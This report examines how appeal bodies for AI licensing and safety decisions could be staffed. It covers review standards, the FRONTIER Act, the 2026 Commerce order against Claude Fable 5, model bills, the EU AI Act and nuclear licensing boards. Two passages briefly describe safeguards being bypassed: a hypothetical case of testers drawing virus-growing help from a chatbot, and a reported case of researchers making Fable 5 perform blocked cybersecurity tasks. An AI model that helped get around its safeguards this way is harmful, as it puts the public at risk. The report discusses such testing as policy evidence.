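# Staffing and design of appeal bodies for AI licensing and safety decisions

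## What an appeal body for AI decisions does

An appeal body is a tribunal, board or panel that hears challenges to a regulator's decisions. In artificial intelligence (AI), these are mostly safety decisions to refuse, limit, suspend or withdraw permission to train, deploy or use a system because of its risks. The company that built the system, or someone else harmed by the decision, asks the appeal body to review it. Some appeal bodies sit inside the regulator and some outside it. Their panels usually include a legal member (a judge or lawyer), who tends to chair. Some also include technical members, who have scientific or engineering training and vote on the outcome. Few appeal bodies for AI exist yet, so most of the evidence about staffing them comes from other fields, such as competition law, where tribunals have long reviewed technical decisions.

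### Decisions that can go to appeal

The clearest example of a decision that could be appealed is the refusal of a licence. US agencies already require companies to show that aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors are safe before selling or operating them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how US courts might treat AI rules, consider requiring similar approval before a developer trains a model, releases its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or offers online access to it. A developer could appeal a refusal at any of these stages.

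A regulator can also grant the licence with conditions, such as allowing only vetted customers to use the model or requiring the developer to keep the weights secret. The developer may accept the licence and contest a single condition. An emergency order is more urgent because it stops or restricts a model that people may already be using, and each day of delay costs the developer money or exposes the public to risk.

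Some schemes would also license the private organisations that test AI models to protect the public, and these evaluators could appeal too. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, would require the government to revoke an evaluator's licence if, among other grounds, the evaluator lost its independence from the AI industry or new technology made its methods obsolete. An appeal over obsolete methods would be a dispute about how to test AI models.

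Older administrative law offers a way to decide which of these decisions should be open to appeal. In *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999), the Administrative Review Council, which advised the Australian government on the subject, started from the broad rule that people should be able to have a decision reviewed if it is likely to affect their interests, unless there is good reason otherwise. The Council specifically included decisions about licences and the approval of auditors, who are the nearest older equivalent of AI evaluators. It excluded rules that apply to everyone, so a developer could not use this kind of review to challenge the computing threshold above which all models need a licence. It also excluded preliminary steps, such as a demand for more documents.

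It is harder to decide whether national security decisions should be open to review. The Council accepted that a few decisions of the highest political importance might be exempt, but it preferred to require a certificate for each one, signed by a minister and laid before Parliament, rather than a blanket exclusion. A blanket exclusion would also cover many ordinary decisions made under the same power. This matters for AI because a regulator could describe almost any order against an advanced model as a security measure.

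### One order from start to finish

The example emergency order below shows how the parts work together. The facts and the panel are invented, but the deadlines are those in the FRONTIER Act.

Government testers find a way around the safeguards of a public chatbot. In 14 of 40 attempts, the model gives usable help with a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. The regulator makes a preliminary finding that the risk is imminent. It would normally notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the fault and reply, but it concludes that there is no time. It must therefore explain in writing why it skipped that stage and serve the explanation with the order restricting the model. The order identifies the model, describes the danger, and sets out the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. It takes effect when the developer receives it.

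The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing and does so on day 8. A decision must follow within 30 days, by day 38. The regulator must hand over the information it relied on and has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. The developer replies that the testers used settings closed to ordinary customers, that textbooks already contain the information the testers obtained, and that a new patch has cut the success rate to 3 in 40.

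A panel of one legal member and two technical members reads the test records and questions both sides' experts. It upholds the order for the public version of the model and lifts it for a group of vetted laboratories. The provisional order expires on day 45 in any case, so the regulator must issue a final order before then to keep the restrictions in place. A final order lasts 90 days, and the regulator can renew it only by making a new finding about the facts at that time.

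Except for constitutional claims, the developer can go to court only after the final order. The court must set a timetable within 10 days of the filing, but the restrictions stay in force unless the court suspends them.

Even this schedule may be too slow. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave the company 90 minutes to comply and ended after 18 days without the company going to court. The Administrative Review Council recognised that some decisions stop having effect before anyone can review them, but it warned against denying review too readily for that reason, since a tribunal can hear urgent cases quickly and suspend an order in the meantime.

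### Merits review and legality review

The panel's powers in this example depend on the type of review. In a merits review, the appeal body reconsiders the facts, law and policy, and decides afresh what the right decision is. Australian lawyers speak of the reviewer "stepping into the shoes" of the original decision-maker. Under the Council's test, a decision must be "correct and preferable", meaning that it must be lawful and, where several lawful decisions were possible, the best one on the facts. Donnelly (2024), in *The Administrative Continuum and Limits on Merits Review in Australia*, explains that Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced an older tribunal under a 2024 Act, reviews decisions in this way.

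In a legality review, the appeal body considers only whether the decision was lawful and reasonable. Freeman (2013), in *Competition Decision Making and Judicial Control*, a speech given while chairing the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal, set out the usual contrast, in which merits review is about whether a decision was "right" and legality review is about whether it was "reasonable". US courts have their own version of the reasonableness test, which Mark and Scher summarise. A court can strike down an agency's rule if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to put down to expertise.

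A legality reviewer of the imaginary order would ask whether the regulator had the power to act, whether it explained why it gave no notice, and whether it considered the patch at all. A good lawyer can answer most of these questions from the documents, but a merits reviewer has to decide whether the patch works.

An appeal panel needs some statistics to judge test results. A patch that cuts successful attacks from 14 in 40 to 3 in 40, or from 35 to 7.5 per cent, may still leave a model easy to attack, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 7.5 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.925²⁰, or about 79 per cent. The attempts may not be independent, however, because a patch may block one trick completely and leave another untouched. The panel must also judge whether a real attacker could obtain settings like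 the testers', and how much the model adds to what a textbook provides. At least one member must know enough to raise these questions.

The remedies also differ. After a legality review, the decision usually goes back to the regulator, which has the technical staff to make it again. A merits reviewer can substitute its own decision, which may mean writing licence conditions that engineers can carry out. Freeman thought substitution could save time by avoiding a second round before the regulator.

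Freeman also warned against putting too much weight on the labels, since in both kinds of review the court examines whether the decision "stacks up" and can do so closely or lightly. This is partly right. A legality reviewer cannot find that an explanation contradicts the evidence without understanding the evidence, so a body limited to legality review still needs some technical help in a case about model testing. The two kinds of review differ in how much technical help the body needs and how often a case will depend on it.

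The regulator's expertise does not remove the need for review. The Council rejected the argument that specialist decisions should be exempt, reasoning that even experts' findings need checking, and pointed out that governments can appoint experts to the reviewing tribunal.

### Where an appeal can go

An appeal can go to an official of the regulator, to an independent tribunal or to an ordinary court. Many systems use more than one of these in sequence.

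An official within the agency is usually the quickest reviewer, because he or she can open the file at once, already has clearance to see confidential test data, and can easily consult the scientists who ran the tests. But such an official is less independent. Freeman describes a common criticism that authorities which investigate a case and then decide it are prone to "confirmation bias", a tendency to reach the decision that supports the original investigation. A reviewer who answers to the head of the same agency is exposed to the same bias. According to Freeman, European human rights law tolerates one authority both investigating and deciding competition penalties, provided that the court hearing the later appeal examines the case closely enough.

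An independent tribunal offers expertise with more distance from the regulator. Freeman argued that a specialist tribunal does not have to relearn the basic concepts in each case, can design its procedures around one type of dispute, and understands how its rulings will affect enforcement more widely. The Competition Appeal Tribunal (2013) also claimed advantages over the general courts in speed, focus and expertise. These are a tribunal's own claims, and Freeman admitted to an obvious interest. The UK's Department for Business, Innovation and Skills (2013) was more doubtful. It accepted the value of combining judicial scrutiny with expert knowledge, but worried that some appeals were long and expensive, and that communications companies might see an appeal as a "one-way bet", with something to gain and little to lose.

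Regulators also object that a specialist tribunal may "go native" and start acting as a second regulator, reopening policy questions that belong to the first. Freeman replied that nobody had produced serious evidence of this in the UK. He conceded, however, that a tribunal that exists under a statute depends on the government that can amend the statute, and that companies or regulators who dislike its rulings can lobby to curtail its powers. The advantages Freeman lists come from hearing similar cases repeatedly, so an AI tribunal with one or two appeals a year would acquire them slowly.

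Ordinary courts have the most secure independence. Judges are also used to complicated evidence, and general courts can handle disputes that combine a safety decision with a contract or constitutional claim. But courts are slower and have less specialist knowledge. They also tend to defer to the regulator, and Milbank's *Challenging Regulatory Decisions* (2025), a law firm's account of English practice, describes the deference in judicial review as substantial. If a court is the only route, a developer may never get anyone outside the regulator to re-examine the tests. This is one reason governments often create a specialist tribunal for technical disputes while the courts keep their general powers, a pattern that Oxera's *Regulatory appeals* describes in the UK.

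### Free speech and the deadline for a decision

The U.S. Constitution may limit the choice. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are suspicious of any rule that requires people to get official permission before they speak. In the leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, that any ban before a court ruling must be as short as possible, and that a final court ruling must come promptly. Maryland's system failed on each point because a cinema owner had to start the court case and prove that the film deserved protection, the ban lasted until the case ended, and nothing guaranteed a quick ruling.

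Mark and Scher apply this line of cases to the licensing of AI models. They argue that if releasing a model counts as speech, a licensing scheme needs clear standards for approval, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a rule that the government must justify a refusal. An appeal body that takes a year, or whose rulings courts cannot review, would put the scheme at risk.

The argument depends on how far the First Amendment covers AI, which the Supreme Court has not decided. Mark and Scher think it probably covers training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and text that people produce with a model, but probably not the weights. The safeguards also don't apply if a court finds that the scheme is content-neutral and regulates only the time, place or manner of speech. Safety tests may not count as neutral, since a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons examines what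 the model writes. Mark and Scher therefore advise lawmakers to plan for strong First Amendment protection.

Due process also applies, whether or not a model is speech. Before the government takes away something a company is entitled to, it must normally provide notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker, though in an emergency the hearing may come afterwards. A licence holder therefore has a stronger claim than a first-time applicant. To judge whether a procedure is adequate, courts weigh the private interest, the government's interest, and the risk of a wrong decision together with the value of extra safeguards. A developer could argue that a panel unable to interpret the test results is more likely to make a wrong decision.

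### The staffing problem

Lawyers have experience with technical evidence because they question experts for a living, and Freeman grants that judges have a reputation for telling false science from true. But AI testing has few settled methods for them to rely on. Mark and Scher expect measures of capability and safety to change within months, so a panel often cannot just check whether the testers followed an accepted method. It has to judge the method itself, and under a timetable like the one above it has about a month to do so.

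The people best able to do this tend to be close to the dispute. Many work for the developers, and others test models for them under contract or work for the regulator whose decision is under appeal. Their conflicts of interest can favor either side, because an expert with ties to a rival company may gain from a refusal. Lawmakers already anticipate this problem with evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, government auditors would report to Congress each year on how independent the evaluators are from the AI industry, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An appeal body would have to fill its seats from the same small supply of specialists. A government can instead appoint them as assessors, who advise the panel without voting, but the lawyers must still decide whether the advice is sound.

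## Who would hear appeals under current AI laws and bills

Under most current AI laws and bills, challenges go to a senior official, a judge, or one and then the other. No law or bill in this section clearly reserves a seat for a technical expert on the body that hears appeals. When legislators include scientists and engineers, they usually have them advise whoever makes the first decision.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

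On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week, while Mythos 5, a more powerful version, was open to few customers. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip makers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says they are usually meant to control sales to specific customers, often in China. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because the letter covered every foreign national anywhere, including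 those living in the United States.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the decision. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to.

Anthropic had a possible route of appeal inside the department. Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which allow anyone directly harmed by a Bureau action to appeal to the Under Secretary within 45 days. The Under Secretary's decision is final. The regulations do not require the Under Secretary to have technical training or to consult anyone who does. Anthropic's appeal would have gone to Kessler, who would have had to overrule a letter from his own superior to grant it.

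Going to court would also have been hard. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions, but export-control functions are exempt from its judicial review provisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Moloney (2025) makes a similar complaint about the Entity List, Commerce's public list of foreign parties that need special licences, saying that companies face long delays, little explanation and limited review by the courts.

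A company can still go to court with a constitutional claim or an argument that the department acted wholly outside its powers. The federal appeals court in Washington heard an argument of the second kind in *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022). FedEx objected that Commerce was holding it liable for carrying controlled goods even when it did not know what was in the packages. The court rejected the claim because a challenger on this ground must show that the agency plainly went beyond its statute, not just that its reading of the law is doubtful.

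This matters because the best legal argument against the Fable letter is that it relies on a doubtful reading of the export rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A chatbot user never sees the model's weights or source code, and the Bureau has said that potential access alone is not a release. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay calls the government's probable position "a considerable stretch", and a challenger might win on that point in an ordinary case. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal authority plausible and the facts murky, and a plausible reading would probably survive the stricter test.

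Another company, Legion Legaltech, did sue the government on June 23. It argued, among other things, that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which sanctions law protects from some government controls. A court could decide that question without technical evidence.

Nobody independent ruled on the technical dispute. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) that researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards should have blocked. According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026), Anthropic responded that the government had described only one narrow method, and only verbally, which was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic added that other public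 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same thing without any trick, and that defenders used this ability every day.

A technical panel could have tested that claim by giving the same codebase to Fable 5 and several rival models, counting the flaws each one found, and checking whether any of them could turn a flaw into a working attack. If the rivals had done as well, taking Fable 5 offline would have done little to protect the public. If Fable 5 had done much better, Anthropic's main factual argument would have failed. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic in an open letter, but the letter is no substitute for such a test.

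The dispute ended in private negotiation. About two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that it lifted the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. In return, by Lutnick's account, the company agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. An appeal body that partly upheld the order might have set similar conditions, but it would have had to give reasons that other companies could read later.

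Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe release. In a statement quoted in AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company asked for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The voluntary framework of August 2026

Ten days before the Fable letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a gentler procedure. Developers could choose to give the government their most advanced models for review for up to a month before release. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were covered, and agencies had until August 1 to design the rest of the procedure.

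According to the Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, the administration reportedly finished this framework in early August but declined to publish it. People outside the process therefore cannot tell whether it allows appeals, who would hear them, or what a developer would have to prove.

In theory, a company needs no appeal from a review it can refuse, but a "voluntary" review may be hard to refuse in practice. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questioned how voluntary the review was because the government had used export controls against a developer so soon after the order. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, went further and wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on criteria it had not specified. If a developer delays a model because it fears another letter, there may be no written decision to review. The older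 rule that people should be able to challenge decisions affecting their interests assumes an identifiable government decision.

Two proposals try to fix this. The Atlantic Council's article proposes that the Commerce Department publish its criteria for restricting a model, including how to appeal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that already tests advanced models, would carry out the safety review, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could act only on the Center's written finding. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. This would put engineers in charge of the first finding, but the article does not say who should hear the appeal. If the Center's scientists wrote the finding, the appeal body would need scientists from outside the Center.

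An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, proposes a new statutory agency that would rule on restrictions, subject to court review. The government would carry the burden of proof throughout. No restriction could last without an independently validated finding, so the choice of validator would matter as much as the choice of judge.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

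The FRONTIER Act, whose timetable the earlier example followed, would give developers more than Anthropic had in June, but the U.S. House bill is listed only as introduced, the first stage of the process. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* lists it as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors.

Section 8 gives the first decision to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This broadly means a present or impending risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but need not follow the advice.

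The developer's challenge then goes back to the Secretary, on the timetable already described. A hearing officer may preside, but the Secretary chooses that officer and makes the final determination. The bill sets no legal or technical qualifications for the officer and does not require the officer to come from outside the department. It also does not provide for the panel of one legal and two technical members in the earlier example, though a Secretary could appoint such a panel to advise.

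This arrangement risks a stronger form of the confirmation bias that critics see in competition authorities, because the same person signs the order and decides whether it was justified. The Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and justify it, which offers some protection, but the U.S. House of Representatives bill does not define the "adequate evidence" it requires. In the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rules for government contracts, that phrase means information sufficient to support a reasonable belief that something happened. If a hearing officer used that meaning, the government could win with evidence that would not persuade a panel that the danger was more likely than not.

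There may also be little technical evidence to examine, because the hearing concerns the provisional order, which the Secretary can issue without any assessment. A final order needs a full finding. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing this kind of risk, the department must apply them in a written technical assessment before making that finding. If the Secretary has published no methods, the bill does not require an assessment at any stage, which gives a cautious department a reason not to publish. An appeal panel would want published methods so that it could check the tests against them.

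The developer could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington. The court would give the agency the usual deference and could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Either side could then appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 30 days.

The hearing before the Secretary is thus the developer's only chance to have someone reconsider the facts afresh. A company cannot safely ignore the order and contest it later, because the bill bars a court that is enforcing a final order from re-examining whether it was valid. The bill also sets penalties of up to $10 million per violation, counts each day as a new violation, and allows prison terms of up to 10 years for people who wilfully disobey.

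A developer can also ask the Secretary to lift an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. This would suit a company that has fixed the fault and does not want to argue about whether it was serious. As with the hearing, the Secretary makes the decision, and determining whether the fix works takes the same technical judgment.

Section 8 would prevent some repeats of the Fable episode. It would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over such an order issued any other way. But an official who cited a security concern below the bill's threshold could argue that export controls were still available. The Fable letter cited a rule about foreign military intelligence and did not mention a catastrophe.

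Only the developer can use the appeal procedure. A licensed evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary does not have to issue an order, and nobody can appeal a decision not to act.

### Evaluators' licences under the same bill

The FRONTIER Act would give less protection to the evaluators it licenses, called independent verification organisations, than to developers. The Under Secretary for AI Security would grant and revoke evaluators' licences, advised by expert panels formed to deal with particular catastrophic risks. The bill provides no hearing or appeal body for an evaluator that loses its licence, though the Under Secretary could add one in the regulations the bill requires.

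An evaluator would therefore probably have to rely on general law. In most cases, the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem before it starts proceedings to revoke the licence. A court could then review whether the revocation was arbitrary. Unlike export law, the FRONTIER Act does not exclude this route for licences.

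Such a case could be very technical. One ground for revocation is that models the evaluator approved did not keep catastrophic risk down to an acceptable level. The evaluator can defend itself by showing that it found the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure came from the developer's refusal to make the fix. Ruling on that defence requires working out why the safeguard failed and whether the recommended fix would have worked. The expert panels could answer these questions, but they would already have advised the Under Secretary on whether to revoke, so the same experts would be checking their own work if they advised on the appeal.

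*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the post of Under Secretary, and that this official must write most of the rules. The line provides only that the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, with no mention of expertise in AI or any other field.

### The Center for AI Policy's model bills

The closest thing to a specialist AI tribunal appears in an unenacted model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published it in April 2024. *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) lists the bill's main parts, which include a new federal agency, a permit system and emergency powers. *RTFB* (Zvi, 2024), Zvi Mowshowitz's point-by-point reading of the bill, describes how decisions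 and appeals would work.

The developer of a "high-concern" system would need separate permits for hardware, for training, for holding the model's weights and for deployment. The agency's head, the Administrator, would appoint human officials called "AI Judges". The agency would pick three at random for each application, and private technical evaluators would help them. The panel would score the application against published criteria, such as how well the developer can predict the system's abilities and stop it if something goes wrong. It would aim to decide within 60 days, and could grant or refuse the permit, attach conditions or ask for changes.

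A developer could appeal the result to a board. The same members would hear every appeal, and they could choose whether to consider an issue afresh (merits review) or conduct a narrower review. After the board's decision, the developer could go to court.

Zvi's account mentions no technical qualification for the judges or the members of the appeal board. It does report strict conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's senior staff, who could not own shares in AI companies, have worked at a leading AI laboratory in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving the agency. The agency could pay many of its staff up to 150 per cent of normal government rates. The higher pay would make it easier to recruit experts, but the conflict-of-interest rules would make it harder to find ones with recent experience.

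The private evaluators would thus supply much of the technical knowledge but have no vote. Drawing judges at random stops a developer or an Administrator from choosing friendly ones, but if only some judges understand model testing, some panels will by chance include none of them and have to take the evaluators' word. If 4 judges in a pool of 12 have technical training, the chance that a random panel of three includes none of them is (8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (12 × 11 × 10), or about 25 per cent. The agency could avoid this by drawing from the technical and non-technical judges separately.

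Zvi objected mainly to the appeal itself. Criminal courts give defendants extra chances because convicting an innocent person is the worst mistake they can make. In AI safety, Zvi argued, the worst mistake is to allow a dangerous model, yet the bill gives companies "multiple bites at the apple". Zvi would rather make the first test easier to pass and allow fewer repeats.

Simple arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose a panel wrongly approves 10 of every 100 unsafe models, the developers of the other 90 all appeal, and the board independently makes the same mistake at the same rate. The board will approve 9 more, so 19 unsafe models get through instead of 10. Appeals also help developers of safe models. If the panel wrongly refuses 10 of every 100 safe models and the board corrects nine of those refusals, only one safe model stays blocked. The value of appeals depends on how the harm of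 approving an unsafe model compares with the harm of blocking a safe one.

The assumption of independence may be too pessimistic. If the board reads the same evaluators' reports as the panel, it will tend to agree with the panel, so it will approve fewer unsafe models on appeal but also correct fewer wrong refusals. A board with its own technical members could correct more of the panel's wrong approvals and wrong refusals, which is the better reason to appoint them.

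The bill also allows appeals from inside the agency. Jules Robins, a reader whose comments Zvi published, praised it for giving a second person there legal standing to contest an Administrator who is not cautious enough. Robins names a Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, who is apparently the same official. If the deputy challenged every approval and the board decided each case afresh, the board would make the final decision on every model, and the number of unsafe approvals in the example would fall back to 10. If the deputy challenged only half of the wrong approvals, the number would be between 14 and 15.

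This partly answers Zvi's objection. The deputy has to notice a bad approval before contesting it, and Robins worried that confidentiality rules could get in the way. The deputy would also be arguing against the head of the same agency, and each challenge would give the board a chance to block a safe model. Still, a challenger who speaks for the public would be a useful addition to the FRONTIER Act, because a board that hears only from refused developers never reviews mistaken approvals.

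The Center for AI Policy published a new version of its bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2025. According to the Center's *Model Legislation* (2025), permits would now depend on independent private audits, whereas in the first version private evaluators helped the judges assess applications. Relying on audits moves more of the technical judgment to the auditor, so a developer who is refused a permit may really be disputing the auditor's findings. If an appeal body could review only the agency's decision, and not the audit behind it, the most important finding in the case would go unchecked.

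### Courts before and after the decision

Anthropic's October 2026 draft bill would require the government to make its case to a federal judge, instead of issuing an order itself and waiting for the company to object. This is close to what *Freedman v. Maryland* required of film censors. It would give the developer an independent decision-maker from the start, which neither the export letter nor the FRONTIER Act does. But federal judges are lawyers, and a judge who has to act on an urgent request may hear very little technical evidence from the developer. The case for a court-appointed expert, or for an assessor beside the judge, would be strongest for these urgent requests.

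The European Union's AI Act of 2024 spreads appeals over several bodies. For some high-risk systems, such as certain medical devices that use AI, a testing organisation called a notified body must examine the product before it goes on sale. The Act requires an appeal procedure against a notified body's decisions, including decisions on certificates. It does not specify who must hear the appeal, how quickly, or with what training, so a manufacturer's appeal might go to a committee of engineers in one country and to lawyers in another. These appeals would be the most like ordinary technical disputes of any in this section, since the question is usually whether a product passed its tests.

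National authorities in the EU can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system. EU product-safety rules require them to give the company at least 10 working days to respond first, unless the matter is too urgent. They must also tell the company what remedies it has. National law sets those remedies, so the appeal body varies by member state.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the developers of general-purpose models itself. It can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company has two months to challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The AI Act gives the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over these fines, so judges can cancel, reduce or increase them.

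The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act does not give judges unlimited jurisdiction over these requests, and a challenge would go through ordinary legality review. Judges therefore have wider powers over fines than over safety measures, although withdrawing a popular model could cost its developer far more than a fine.

EU judges hear appeals without technical members. The AI Act creates a scientific panel, whose members the Commission must select for current scientific or technical expertise and who must be independent of AI developers. This is the clearest technical qualification in any of these schemes. But the panel advises the Commission and can warn it about dangerous models, and it has no role in appeals. Appointing its members to hear appeals would also be awkward, because a company could object that they had helped build the case against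 it.

The draft of Ghana's Emerging Technologies Bill provides no tribunal to hear appeals. Under a statute without one, a company that wants an independent ruling has to rely on the ordinary courts and whatever review the general law allows.

The table lists the main ways to challenge a decision. "None" in the fourth column means that the law or bill requires no technical qualifications for the people who hear the challenge.

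| Instrument | Who decides first | Who hears the challenge | Technical qualification | Deadline | Standard of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control order, June 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | Under Secretary; courts for constitutional claims and clear excess of power | None | 45 days to appeal inside the department | Reconsideration inside the department; very narrow in court |
| US voluntary framework, August 2026 | Government reviewers | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
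| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary, with an optional hearing officer; then the Washington district court | None | 10 days to apply, 30 to decide | "Adequate evidence" at the hearing; arbitrariness in court |
| FRONTIER Act, evaluators' licences (bill) | Under Secretary for AI Security, with expert advice | No appeal body; probably the ordinary courts | None | None in the bill | Probably arbitrariness |
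| Center for AI Policy model bill, 2024 | Three AI Judges drawn at random | Fixed appeal board, then the courts | None in Zvi's account | 60-day target for the first decision | Afresh, if the board chooses |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Notified body | An appeal procedure that the Act leaves open | None | None in the Act | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, fines on developers of general-purpose models | European Commission | General Court, then Court of Justice | None | Two months to bring the case | Unlimited jurisdiction over the fine |

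## Tribunals that already seat technical members

Current AI laws and bills use technical experts as advisers, but governments have let them vote on appeals in other fields for decades. Members who are not lawyers vote on the outcome in all six tribunals below, which hear disputes about nuclear sites, patents, chemicals, transport, the environment and competition. The tribunals differ in how many technical members sit on a panel, whether the law reserves seats for them, and how closely a member's training must match the case.

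### Nuclear licensing boards in the United States

The Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards hear disputes over licences for reactors and other nuclear facilities. Section 191 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issues the licences, set up three-member boards. One member must be qualified in running administrative hearings, and the other two must have the "technical or other qualifications" that the Commission thinks suit the issues. The words "or other" would let the Commission appoint an economist, for example, although the NRC says the statute requires the usual mix of one lawyer and two experts in the scientific fields under dispute. The technical seats therefore depend partly on the agency's habit of filling them with scientists.

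Board members come from a standing pool. The NRC regulation *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel* allows the pool any number of full-time and part-time judges, who may be lawyers, physicists, engineers or environmental scientists. The Commission or the pool's chief judge chooses three for each case. The judges are all NRC employees, but the NRC says that federal law and agency policy make them independent of the Commission, and that its rules separate them from everyone involved in the case, including the agency's own staff. The commissioners can review a board's ruling.

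The rules also provide for absences. The Commission or the chief judge can name an alternate member with legal qualifications, technical qualifications or both, according to the eCFR, the official online edition of US federal rules. The quorum rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, lets a board sit with two members only if one of them is the legal member.

These cases are usually brought by a state, a tribe or a local group that opposes a licence the applicant expects to get. Refused applicants bring few of them. The opponent files a "contention", a specific claim that the application does not meet a legal requirement. If the board admits the contention, it holds a hearing on the evidence.

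The NRC rewrote this procedure in 2026. A May 2025 executive order had told the agency to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and its hearings did not fit that timetable. According to the draft rule, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), boards sometimes overran the existing milestones substantially. As the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains, the final rule applies to cases that the agency announces on or after December 3, 2026, and sorts them into three tracks by complexity. The NRC expects the two slower tracks to take about 11 to 13.5 months and the fastest less than six.

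Most of the time saved comes from starting hearings earlier. Hearings used to wait until NRC staff had finished their technical review, but Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that they will now begin as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention. This probably makes the technical members more important, because they may have to judge a safety claim before the agency's engineers have finished their analysis.

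The overhaul did not change the make-up of the boards. The NRC chose them as the default body for licensing disputes because they are independent, combine legal and technical expertise, and can concentrate on hearings. They will now also hear disputes over licence transfers, which the commissioners used to hear themselves. The NRC was under heavy pressure to go faster, but it evidently did not see the technical members as the cause of delay.

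The new rule has two limits as a model for AI appeals. Its three tracks do not cover enforcement cases or application denials, which are the closest nuclear equivalents of an AI safety decision. And after a set date, anyone raising a new issue must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record. That restriction may suit a reactor design, but it would suit a chatbot less well because people constantly find new ways around its safeguards.

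The agency has also changed the separate hearings it must hold for certain licences even when nobody objects. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), a law firm's account, describes the new process as streamlined, with more emphasis on early public participation.

### A worked case: fighter jets and spent nuclear fuel

In one nuclear case, a single technical finding decided whether a site passed its safety test. Private Fuel Storage, a group of electricity companies, wanted to keep up to 40,000 tonnes of used reactor fuel in casks on the Goshute reservation in Skull Valley, Utah. Air Force F-16s flew down the valley several thousand times a year on their way to a training range. The State of Utah opposed the licence, arguing that a jet could crash into the casks. Under a test the Commission had already set, the company did not have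 to design for a crash if the chance of one was below one in a million per year.

The company estimated the chance with a standard NRC formula, to which it added a factor of its own, R:

P = (C × N × A ÷ W) × R

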